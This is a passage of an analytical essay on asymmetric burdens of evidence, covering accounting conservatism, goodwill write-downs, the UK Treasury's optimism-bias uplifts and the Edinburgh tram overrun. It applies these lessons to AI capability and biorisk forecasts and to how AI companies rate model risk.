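Researchers call this conditional conservatism, because it depends on news. Under unconditional conservatism, a company reports low values whatever the news, for example by treating all research spending as an immediate cost even when the research is going well. This resembles the padded cancer estimates that Nichols and Zeckhauser criticised. Only conditional conservatism is an asymmetric burden of justification, since it requires stronger evidence for good news than for bad.

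### Measuring the asymmetry

In 1997 the accounting researcher Sudipta Basu proposed a way to measure conditional conservatism. Share prices react quickly to good and bad news alike, but earnings reflect the news only when it meets the accountants' standard of evidence. If that standard is lower for losses, earnings should follow share prices more closely on the way down than on the way up. Basu tested this on American companies from 1963 to 1990 with the formula:

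earnings / opening share price = a₀ + a₁D + b₀R + b₁(D × R)

R is the return on the company's shares over the year, and D is 1 if that return was negative and 0 otherwise. Earnings respond to good news by b₀ and to bad news by b₀ + b₁. Basu estimated b₀ at 0.059 and b₁ at 0.216. A 20 percent gain on the shares therefore went with about 1.2 cents more in earnings per dollar of opening share price, and a 20 percent loss with about 5.5 cents less. Earnings responded nearly five times as strongly to bad news as to good news, and most of the good news was recorded only in later years' accounts.

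Patatoukas and Thomas (2011), in *More Evidence of Bias in the Differential Timeliness Measure of Conditional Conservatism*, argued that researchers should stop using this measure. Their most telling test replaced this year's earnings with last year's. This year's news cannot have affected last year's earnings, so b₁ should have been about zero, but it was clearly positive. They attributed this result to differences in share price. Companies with low-priced shares tend to have more volatile returns, and their earnings also differ relative to price, for reasons unrelated to caution.

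Ball, Kothari and Nikolaev (2013) replied in *On Estimating Conditional Conservatism* that the advice was "excessively alarmist". They repeated the test and found the same problem, with a b₁ of 0.249 for current earnings and 0.148 for last year's. But the false asymmetry remained when they sorted companies into 50 groups with nearly identical share prices, so they concluded that share prices were not the cause. They attributed it to lasting differences between companies in the earnings and returns that investors expect. When they subtracted each company's own average earnings and adjusted the returns for company size and valuation, the false asymmetry almost vanished, and b₁ for current earnings fell to 0.093. On these figures, earnings still respond about three times as strongly to bad news as to good.

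*Placebo Tests of Conditional Conservatism* (2016) found that the corrected measure was still biased upward, and Dutta and Patatoukas (2017), in *Identifying Conditional Conservatism in Financial Accounting Data*, predicted a positive b₁ even for companies that apply no conservatism. *Debiasing the Measurement of Conditional Conservatism* proposed four more corrections. Harakeh, Lee and Walker (2024), in *Understanding How the Effects of Conditional Conservatism Measurement Bias Vary with the Research Context*, compared Basu's measure with two newer ones. All three gave similar results on whether companies became more conservative after a policy change. Basu's measure was less reliable for explaining why some companies are more conservative than others, because its results depended more on how researchers set up the test.

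Companies almost certainly record losses on weaker evidence than gains, since many accounting rules require it. For example, they must write down unsold stock when its value drops below what they paid, but normally can't write it up when its value rises above that. The size of the effect is uncertain, and so are many findings about which companies are most cautious. Those findings would be the obvious evidence on whether this asymmetry restrains the managers with the most to gain from optimism.

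### Lenders and lawsuits

Watts attributes the survival of conservatism partly to contracts. A lender can never receive more than it is owed, so it cares more about a borrower's losses than about the borrower's gains. Loan agreements often restrict dividends or new borrowing when a company's accounts deteriorate, and these limits work only if the accounts record losses promptly. Shareholders have a similar problem with bonuses, because a company that pays a manager for a gain that never arrives may struggle to recover the money, especially if the manager has left. Requiring strong evidence for gains delays the bonus until the gain is more certain.

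Watts also points out that shareholders are much more likely to sue when profits were overstated than when they were understated, which gives managers and auditors their own reason to be careful. American drug makers have had a comparable reason to add warnings since *Wyeth v. Levine*.

On this view, conservatism lasted because people with money at stake wanted it, and not only because regulators imposed it. A bank that distrusts a company's accounts can charge more for a loan or refuse to lend. Few people can put similar pressure on an AI company to rate its models cautiously, because the likely victims of a misused model have no contract with its developer. Insurers and large customers might apply some of that pressure, but mostly to protect themselves.

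### Goodwill: when managers judge their own purchases

Conservatism has restrained managers much less where outsiders cannot check the evidence. When a company pays $100 million for a business whose identifiable assets, minus its debts, are worth $60 million, it records the other $40 million as an asset called goodwill. American companies used to write goodwill off gradually, over as many as 40 years, and also had to write it down if they no longer expected to recover its value. In 2001 a new standard, SFAS 142, replaced the gradual write-off with regular tests, which required companies to write goodwill down if its estimated fair value had dropped below the recorded amount.

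Under the new rule, goodwill keeps its recorded value until managers conclude that a business they bought has lost value. Their estimate depends partly on what they intend to do with that business, which outsiders cannot verify, and admitting a loss would embarrass them. The rule is therefore less conservative than it looks, even though it lets a company write goodwill down but never up.

The US standard-setter expected managers to use their estimates of goodwill's value to share what they privately knew about future cash flows. *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required Goodwill Impairment* (Ramanna and Watts, 2012) tested this on companies whose market values suggested that their goodwill had lost value. It found no sign that managers who recorded no loss had good private reasons for optimism, and some evidence that managers avoided write-downs to protect their pay and reputations.

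Li and Sloan (2017), in *Has goodwill accounting gone bad?*, found that the new standard led to relatively inflated goodwill and late write-downs. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Alpha Architect's *Have Goodwill Accounting Gone Bad?* (2011), the write-downs came two years or more after a company's performance and share returns had begun to worsen. Investors did not fully anticipate the write-downs, so the delay probably misled some of them.

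Neither study shows that managers were lying. Private information is hard to detect, and a manager may sincerely believe that the stock market has undervalued an acquisition, since motivated reasoning would produce that belief. The new standard also took effect soon after a stock-market crash, so the standard was not the only thing that changed. But both studies suggest delay, and managers had the motive and the discretion to cause it.

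Gradual write-offs avoided part of this problem because they did not require anyone to admit a mistake. A company that writes off $40 million of goodwill evenly over 20 years deducts $2 million a year, so $20 million remains after ten years. If the acquisition then fails, managers have half as much to conceal. But the deduction is the same for a good acquisition as for a bad one, so investors cannot use it to tell the two apart. An AI company could apply the same idea by letting every low risk rating expire after a fixed period unless new tests support it.

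The American rules have since moved further towards relying on managers' judgment. Since 2011, a company can skip the full calculation if it first judges, from general evidence about the business and its market, that goodwill has probably not lost value. A company can now conclude that there is no loss with less work than it needs to conclude that there is one, which is the opposite of conservatism.

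Late recognition of losses may also affect how managers spend money. Huber and McClure (2025), in *Accounting for Goodwill*, point out that the treatment of goodwill may influence how much managers bid for another company if they care about reported earnings. A manager who expects to control when the loss on a bad purchase shows up in the accounts has less reason to avoid overpaying.

### How caution flatters later years

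Conservatism has costs even when managers apply it honestly. A company whose accounts understate its assets may pay more to borrow, or its owners may sell their shares too cheaply. Understating an asset's value also makes later profits look too high. Suppose a company owns a machine recorded at $100 million with ten years of use left, and deducts $10 million a year for wear. If it writes the machine down by $40 million out of excessive caution, it deducts only $6 million a year afterwards. Its reported profit is $40 million too low this year and $4 million too high in each of the next ten.

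Managers can exploit rules that make losses easy to record, because these rules give them some control over when profits appear. A new chief executive may write off as much as possible in the first year, blame the previous management and then take credit for the recovery. The write-off looks prudent, so an auditor who worries mainly about overstated profits has little reason to object. Similarly, if a rule accepts any high risk rating without question, an AI company could exaggerate the danger of one model to make the next look like an improvement.

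### Two boards disagree about prudence

This reversal was one reason the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) removed conservatism from its framework, the general principles it uses to write specific rules. FASB wrote the relevant chapter with the International Accounting Standards Board, which sets the rules used in many other countries, and both adopted it in 2010. FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018), a later amended version, still leaves out conservatism and gives the original reasons. FASB held that financial information should be neutral and that telling people to be prudent is likely to bias it. Understating assets in one period also often leads to overstated performance later, which FASB thought could not be called prudent.

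Some commenters on the drafts argued that bias is not always undesirable, especially when it makes information more relevant to some users. FASB acknowledged that people had sometimes used conservative estimates to offset managers' optimism, but did not accept this as a reason to keep the principle.

The international board brought the word "prudence" back in 2018. It says in the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework* that it did so because removing the word had caused confusion, and because caution can help to counter a "natural bias that management may have towards optimism". But the board defined prudence as care in making judgments under uncertainty, and insisted that companies should neither overstate nor understate their assets.

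Several respondents wanted the board to go further and require stronger evidence for gains than for losses as a general principle. They argued that:

- investors worry more about losses than about missed gains
- many existing rules are already asymmetric, and a stated principle would make them more consistent
- delaying gains stops today's shareholders from taking out money at the expense of future ones
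- lower reported profits limit managers' pay and so their opportunism

The board refused to adopt a general rule because it thought one might stop companies from reporting real gains on investments whose market prices had risen, or let them record an asset at less than an unbiased estimate of its value. It also noted that accounts are only one factor companies consider when setting dividends and pay. It still allowed individual standards to be asymmetric where that gives investors the most useful information, and cited the unequal thresholds for lawsuits as an example.

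The two boards therefore differ less than their wording suggests. Neither accepts a general asymmetric burden, and both keep asymmetric rules for particular items. Their position is also close to that of Nichols and Zeckhauser, who wanted accurate estimates and would leave caution to the decision-maker. For example, a lender that receives unbiased accounts can add its own safety margin.

The weakness of that position is that it depends on unbiased estimates. If managers lean towards optimism, asking them to be equally careful about gains and losses will not necessarily correct the lean. Watts sees the higher standard for gains as a way to offset managers' bias, and warned in 2003 that standard-setters who tried to abolish conservatism without understanding why it existed would probably fail. *Conservatism as a Defining Principle for Accounting* goes further, arguing that conservatism should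 define what accounts report to investors instead of being one desirable quality among several. The goodwill studies support the worry about bias, but they also weaken the case for conservatism as the remedy, because a low standard for recording losses does not make managers record a loss sooner if they can avoid finding it.

### What AI ratings lack

Company accounts have several protections that AI risk ratings mostly lack. An outside auditor examines the accounts and can refuse to approve them. The company pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest like that of the commercial ethics boards, but auditors work to common standards and can be sued for carelessness. AI companies choose which outsiders see their evidence, and those outsiders usually cannot withhold approval.

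Companies also report every year under largely the same rules, so a reader can compare this year's estimates with last year's. Anthropic defined its threshold for automated research in four ways within six months, which makes such a comparison very difficult.

The greatest difference is that cash eventually exposes errors in accounts. Over a company's whole life, its total profit must equal the cash it receives minus the cash it pays out, leaving aside dealings with its owners. A manager can move profit from one year to another but cannot create it permanently. The lawsuit ends, and the acquired business's earnings become known. An AI model that never causes a disaster may still have been dangerous, and its developer may replace it before anyone finds out. If managers can delay bad news for two years despite auditors, annual reports and eventual cash results, AI companies could probably delay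 it for longer.

An AI company could recreate a small part of that reckoning by making predictions with each low risk rating, such as how many serious jailbreaks outsiders will report within six months. Comparing the predictions with the results would show whether the company tends to be too optimistic, but not whether it judged the chance of a catastrophe correctly.

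## Forecasts that err in a known direction

The British government compares forecasts with results for its construction projects and uses the errors to correct new estimates. Officials who plan a railway or a hospital tend to expect it to cost less, open sooner and do more good than it does, a tendency the Treasury calls optimism bias. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow when they propose significant spending, requires planners to raise their estimates of cost and time at the outset and to lower their estimates of benefits.

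A department should base the adjustment on its own past errors. If it has no records, it can use the generic percentages in supplementary guidance, HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*. These come from a 2002 study by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, which reviewed 50 large public projects from the previous 20 years:

| Type of project | Added to capital cost (upper, lower) | Added to construction time (upper, lower) |
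|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings, such as offices | 24%, 2% | 4%, 1% |
| Non-standard buildings, such as specialist hospitals | 51%, 4% | 39%, 2% |
| Standard civil engineering, such as most new roads | 44%, 3% | 20%, 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering, such as innovative rail projects | 66%, 6% | 25%, 3% |
| Equipment and software development | 200%, 10% | 54%, 10% |

(For outsourced services, the guidance adds up to 41 percent to operating costs.) The upper figure is the average past overrun, measured from when planners write an outline business case, so many projects did worse. The lower figure is the target for a well-managed project by the time the government signs the contract.

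Planners must start with the upper figure. To reduce it, they need "clear and tangible evidence" that they have dealt with specific causes of overrun, and someone independent should verify that evidence. This burden of justification is asymmetric, and the Treasury bases its size on past errors rather than on how much harm an overrun would do. A planner who adds 51 percent to the estimated cost of a specialist hospital is correcting the estimate, not being cautious, because such buildings have on average cost about that much more than planners expected.

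### Earning a reduction

The guidance works through the example of a specialist hospital that planners expect to cost £100 million. With the full 51 percent added, the estimate is £151 million. Mott MacDonald had estimated how much each cause contributed to past overruns on buildings of this type, and the planners claim credit for five of them:

| Cause of overrun | Share of the uplift | How far the planners have dealt with it | Reduction |
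|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate business case | 23% | 40% | 9.2% |
| Poor information about the project | 6% | Fully | 6% |
| Poor contractors | 5% | Fully | 5% |
| Complex design | 3% | Fully | 3% |
| Site conditions | 1% | Fully | 1% |

For example, the planners get full credit for the contractors by considering only firms that have already delivered this type of project. The reductions add up to about 24 percent of the uplift, which falls from 51 percent to about 39 percent. The estimate becomes £139 million, plus £0.89 million for reducing the risks. The planners have removed about £11 million from the estimate, and a reviewer can see what they did to justify each part of the reduction.

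The 2026 Green Book keeps the rule but describes the reduction more simply, as proportional to the risk that planners have prevented. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (June 2026) describes an unusual engineering project with a base estimate of £100 million and an uplift of £66 million. The planners identify a risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it entirely. The uplift falls to £36 million and the base estimate rises to £110 million, so the total drops from £166 million to £146 million. The planners estimate the size of the risk themselves, and if they exaggerate it, they can remove more of the uplift than is justified.

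The percentages are also old. Slides for HM Treasury's *The 2020 Green Book review and Refresh* promised new values in early 2021, but the June 2026 example still cites guidance from 2013 and uses Mott MacDonald's 66 percent.

### Whether estimates improved

Planners' unadjusted estimates are still too low on average. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020), a report by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects for the Department for Transport, compared final costs with base estimates. It drew largely on a database built by Bent Flyvbjerg, the Oxford professor who did most to bring this method into infrastructure planning. In a worldwide sample, the average overrun was 30 percent for 355 rail projects and 22 percent for 977 road projects. The average for the 202 British road projects was 20 percent.

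These figures exclude any allowance for risk or optimism, so they measure the bias in the raw estimate, not whether the uplift corrects it. The Department for Transport (DfT) made this distinction when it published a separate study of British rail projects. With the uplifts and contingencies then in use, final costs averaged only 7 percent above the estimates. However, the study covered only completed projects, so it left out a group of large rail schemes still under construction.

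The best evidence for the rule comes from *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021). Park examined 39 large British transport projects approved after the rule took effect in 2003 and completed before 2019. They exceeded their estimates by 5 percent on average, compared with 38 percent for Mott MacDonald's projects. Park also compared them with 68 American projects whose planners had not used the method. The British budgets were meant to be sufficient half the time, and 62 percent of the projects stayed within them. The American budgets were meant to be sufficient 70 percent of the time, but only 53 percent of the projects stayed within them.

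The fall from 38 to 5 percent probably overstates the improvement. Mott MacDonald's sample included many kinds of public project, while Park's was mostly roads. Park could not include cancelled or unfinished projects, which may have been among the worst. Part of the fall is also automatic, since a project with the same final cost shows a smaller overrun against a larger budget. The larger budget makes the forecast more accurate, which is the rule's purpose, but it doesn't make the project cheaper. The rule also did little to narrow the spread of outcomes, and one British project still exceeded its budget by 176 percent.

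English road schemes improved too, though perhaps for other reasons. In *Project delivery performance*, Chapman (2024) found that schemes completed between 2001 and 2008 typically ran 11 percent over budget, while those completed between 2009 and 2016 typically came in 6 percent under. Chapman credits various changes in policy and management and does not isolate the effect of the uplift. He used only published data, and objects that outsiders cannot check Flyvbjerg's database because it isn't public.

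Forecasts of benefits did not improve. Chapman found that two thirds of the schemes delivered less benefit per pound than planners had predicted. The gap seems to have grown in the later period, when the median forecast was 4.6 pounds of benefit per pound spent and the median result was 2.7. The Treasury's rule covers benefits, but Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend a percentage for them, and the transport department applied the method only to costs, according to Park. Planners who can no longer make a scheme attractive by underestimating its cost can still overestimate its benefits. Similarly, an AI company under a strict rule about its models' abilities could become more generous in judging how well its safeguards work.

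### How Edinburgh avoided the uplift

The Edinburgh tram shows how planners can defeat the rule while appearing to follow it. The city budgeted £545 million for a line from the airport to Newhaven, but according to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*, a shorter line eventually cost £835.7 million. *Risk and Optimism Bias*, a chapter of the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's report, examines how the council's tram company handled the uplift.

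The company first classed the tram as standard civil engineering, which carried an uplift of 44 percent. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that this class consisted of road projects and that the tram belonged in the non-standard class, at 66 percent. The available funding could cover the lower uplift but not the higher one. A risk manager admitted that the higher figure would have alarmed funders or made the project look undeliverable.

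By the final business case in 2007, the company had removed the uplift. It argued that it had studied the risks so thoroughly that its own risk allowance, about 12 percent, was enough. Flyvbjerg saw this confidence as the very optimism the uplift is meant to correct. The company's plan also depended on finishing the design and moving underground pipes and cables before the main construction began, and it was already clear that neither would happen in time.

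When the contractors' prices rose in February 2008, the company also cut the risk allowance from about £49 million to £30 million, which left the total unchanged. The inquiry found no justification for this and concluded that the company was trying to make the price appear to fit the budget. In May, another risk manager typed fixed numbers over the formulas in the risk spreadsheet and told colleagues by email that this would help get the result past the council.

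The full uplift would have given the council a warning but not an accurate forecast. The final business case put the cost at £498 million, or about £449 million without the risk allowance. Adding 66 percent to the lower figure gives about £745 million, which is £200 million more than the available funding but £90 million less than the final cost of the shorter line.

Flyvbjerg partly blamed the guidance because it lets planners reduce the uplift if they judge that they have managed the risks well, and that judgment is itself optimistic. He would accept a reduction only if data supported it, such as a team's documented record of beating the average, and said he had never seen a reduction prove justified. He helped to write later guidance for the transport department, so he was comparing the Treasury's approach with his own. But a post on an LSE blog also criticised the government for starting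 with the highest uplift for the high-speed railway HS2 and then reducing it step by step as officials identified risks and planned how to deal with them.

### Spending the allowance and shading the estimate

An uplift may also become less useful if planners treat the allowance as part of the budget. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that "if the money is there, it's going to be spent". He suggested making the allowance hard to draw on and sharing any savings with the contractor. The Green Book tells departments that in most cases they should not give the contingency to the project, but should use it when working out what reserves they may need.

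Planners could also lower the base estimate because they know someone will raise it. If a planner expects a railway to cost £100 million, a 66 percent uplift raises the estimate to £166 million. If the planner submits £90 million instead, the uplift raises it to only about £150 million, which may be low enough for approval. If many planners did this, overruns on the base estimate would grow, the next review would recommend a higher uplift, and planners would have a reason to lower their estimates further.

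Park's results suggest that shading has not cancelled the correction, since the adjusted estimates were close to final costs on average. They are weaker evidence that projects spent no more than they needed to, because a project also finishes on budget if its planners estimated too much and spent it all.

The founders of the method disagreed about how well it works against deliberate distortion. Flyvbjerg expected it to do little where planners misstate costs to win approval. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work inspired it, told Park that if an independent body checks the estimates, the method should reduce this error too, because it replaces the planners' judgment with past results. The British data support Kahneman's view, but in Edinburgh the company chose the reference class and then dropped the uplift, so past results never replaced its judgment.

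### Forecasts of what AI can do

Forecasts of AI's abilities have also often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on two standard tests a year later. As he reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the forecasters expected 12.7 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best model scored 50.3 percent. On a broad test of academic knowledge, they expected 57.1 percent and the best model scored 67.5 percent.

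A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions about politics and economics. In 2025 it checked the questions that had come due, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. These are the probabilities that AI experts and superforecasters had given to the progress that actually occurred:

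| Test | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Broad academic knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The median expert had expected the Olympiad result in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved it in July 2025.

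These four misses are weaker evidence than they look, because the same people made all the forecasts at the same time. If they failed to foresee how fast language models would improve, that one mistake would have made all four forecasts wrong. The infrastructure record is stronger evidence because it covers hundreds of projects planned by many teams over decades. In the same tournament, the AI forecasters expected too much progress in some climate technologies, so a correction based on their AI answers should apply only to AI.

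Extending past trends also gave forecasts that were too low. In March 2025 METR reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It measured length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and the best model at the time could complete tasks of about an hour. At that rate, the length would have reached about three hours by February 2026, but METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that month. METR warned that this estimate was very imprecise, but even the bottom of its range was six hours.

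People who expected very rapid progress have erred the other way. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, in which AI automates AI research within about two years. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the forecast pace. The direction of the error therefore depends on who is forecasting as well as on the question. An AI company would need to know how its own evaluators had erred, because a correction based on superforecasters' errors could make a team that expects very rapid progress less accurate.

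### Forecasts of harm

Forecasts of the harm AI will do have almost no track record. FRI's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about AI's abilities and the harm it might do. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

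Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did it within months of the survey, according to testing by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The experts' forecast was therefore about five years too late, and by their own reasoning, the higher estimate of risk already applied. They also thought that screening synthetic DNA orders and strengthening safeguards on AI models would bring the risk back down to about 0.4 percent.

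Nobody can yet tell whether 0.3 or 1.5 percent is closer to the truth. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7 percent on the lower estimate and 98.5 percent on the higher one, so it favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.012. It would take about 190 such years to favour it tenfold (ln 10 / ln(0.997/0.985)). One epidemic with a known human cause would favour the higher estimate fivefold, but people would still have to establish whether AI had contributed.

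Forecasts of outcomes between a test score and a catastrophe are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, and they do not all err in the same direction. The designers of the laboratory trial with novices overestimated how many people would succeed, both with AI and without it, so part of their error was underestimating how hard laboratory work is. A forecaster could have underestimated models' knowledge while overestimating what beginners would achieve with them.

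Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. FRI found no meaningful relationship between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and how much long-term risk they predicted. The superforecasters' larger errors in forecasting AI test results are some reason to doubt their views on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but they do not show that the experts' extinction estimate is more accurate.

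### Programmers who expected to be faster

Programmers in METR's 2025 trial made a large forecasting error in the opposite direction from most forecasts of AI ability. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, but it increased the time by 19 percent, with a plausible range from 2 to 39 percent. After finishing, they still believed AI had reduced their time by 20 percent.

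Outsiders did no better, with economists predicting that AI would save 39 percent of the time and machine-learning experts predicting 38 percent. Models were improving faster on tests than most forecasters expected, but people overestimated how much the models would help in familiar, complicated code. METR later doubted Anthropic's staff survey partly because of this result.

The slowdown does not appear to have lasted. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it the following February. Developers from the original trial now finished about 18 percent sooner with AI, with a range from 38 percent sooner to 9 percent later. The estimate for new recruits was 4 percent sooner. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to do some tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. It judged the data too weak to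 give a reliable figure and decided to redesign the study.

Anyone who had used the first trial to correct programmers' estimates would have needed a new correction within about a year. The Edinburgh inquiry recommended that governments review their uplifts at least every five years. That may be often enough for railways, but an AI company would have to update its corrections with nearly every major model.

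### What a forecasting record can justify

An AI company could apply the Treasury's rule to the forecasts it already makes about its models. Suppose its evaluators have made ten forecasts of how the next model would score on a set of dangerous tasks, and those forecasts were on average 12 points too low. If they now predict 50 percent, the company should plan for 62 percent. It could reduce the correction only with evidence that the evaluators had removed a known cause of error, such as failing to give earlier models good tools. If the past forecasts had instead been 12 points too high on average, the same rule would lower the new forecast to 38 percent.

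Companies would have to keep their questions stable long enough to build such a record. Nobody can properly grade Anthropic's forecast that its models could soon cross the old threshold for automated research, because the company replaced that threshold within weeks. A company that redefines a threshold could keep scoring its models against the old definition, so that its earlier predictions can still be graded.

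A correction should also be applied only to the kind of forecast whose errors it was based on. The British transport review found that land and property cost, on average, 4 percent less than planners had estimated, so adding the uplift for railways to those estimates would have made them less accurate. Similarly, forecasters' record on AI tests justifies expecting new abilities sooner than they predict, but not raising their estimates of how many people would misuse those abilities or how often those people would succeed.

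In the biological risk study, correcting the experts' forecast of when AI would match virologists raises their estimate of the annual risk from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. A reviewer who then raised the 1.5 percent because experts underestimate AI would be correcting the same error twice, and the caution would compound as it did in the old estimates of cancer risk. A company might still have good reason to restrict a model at 1.5 percent, or at a much lower figure, but the reason would have to be that an epidemic is much worse than a delayed release.
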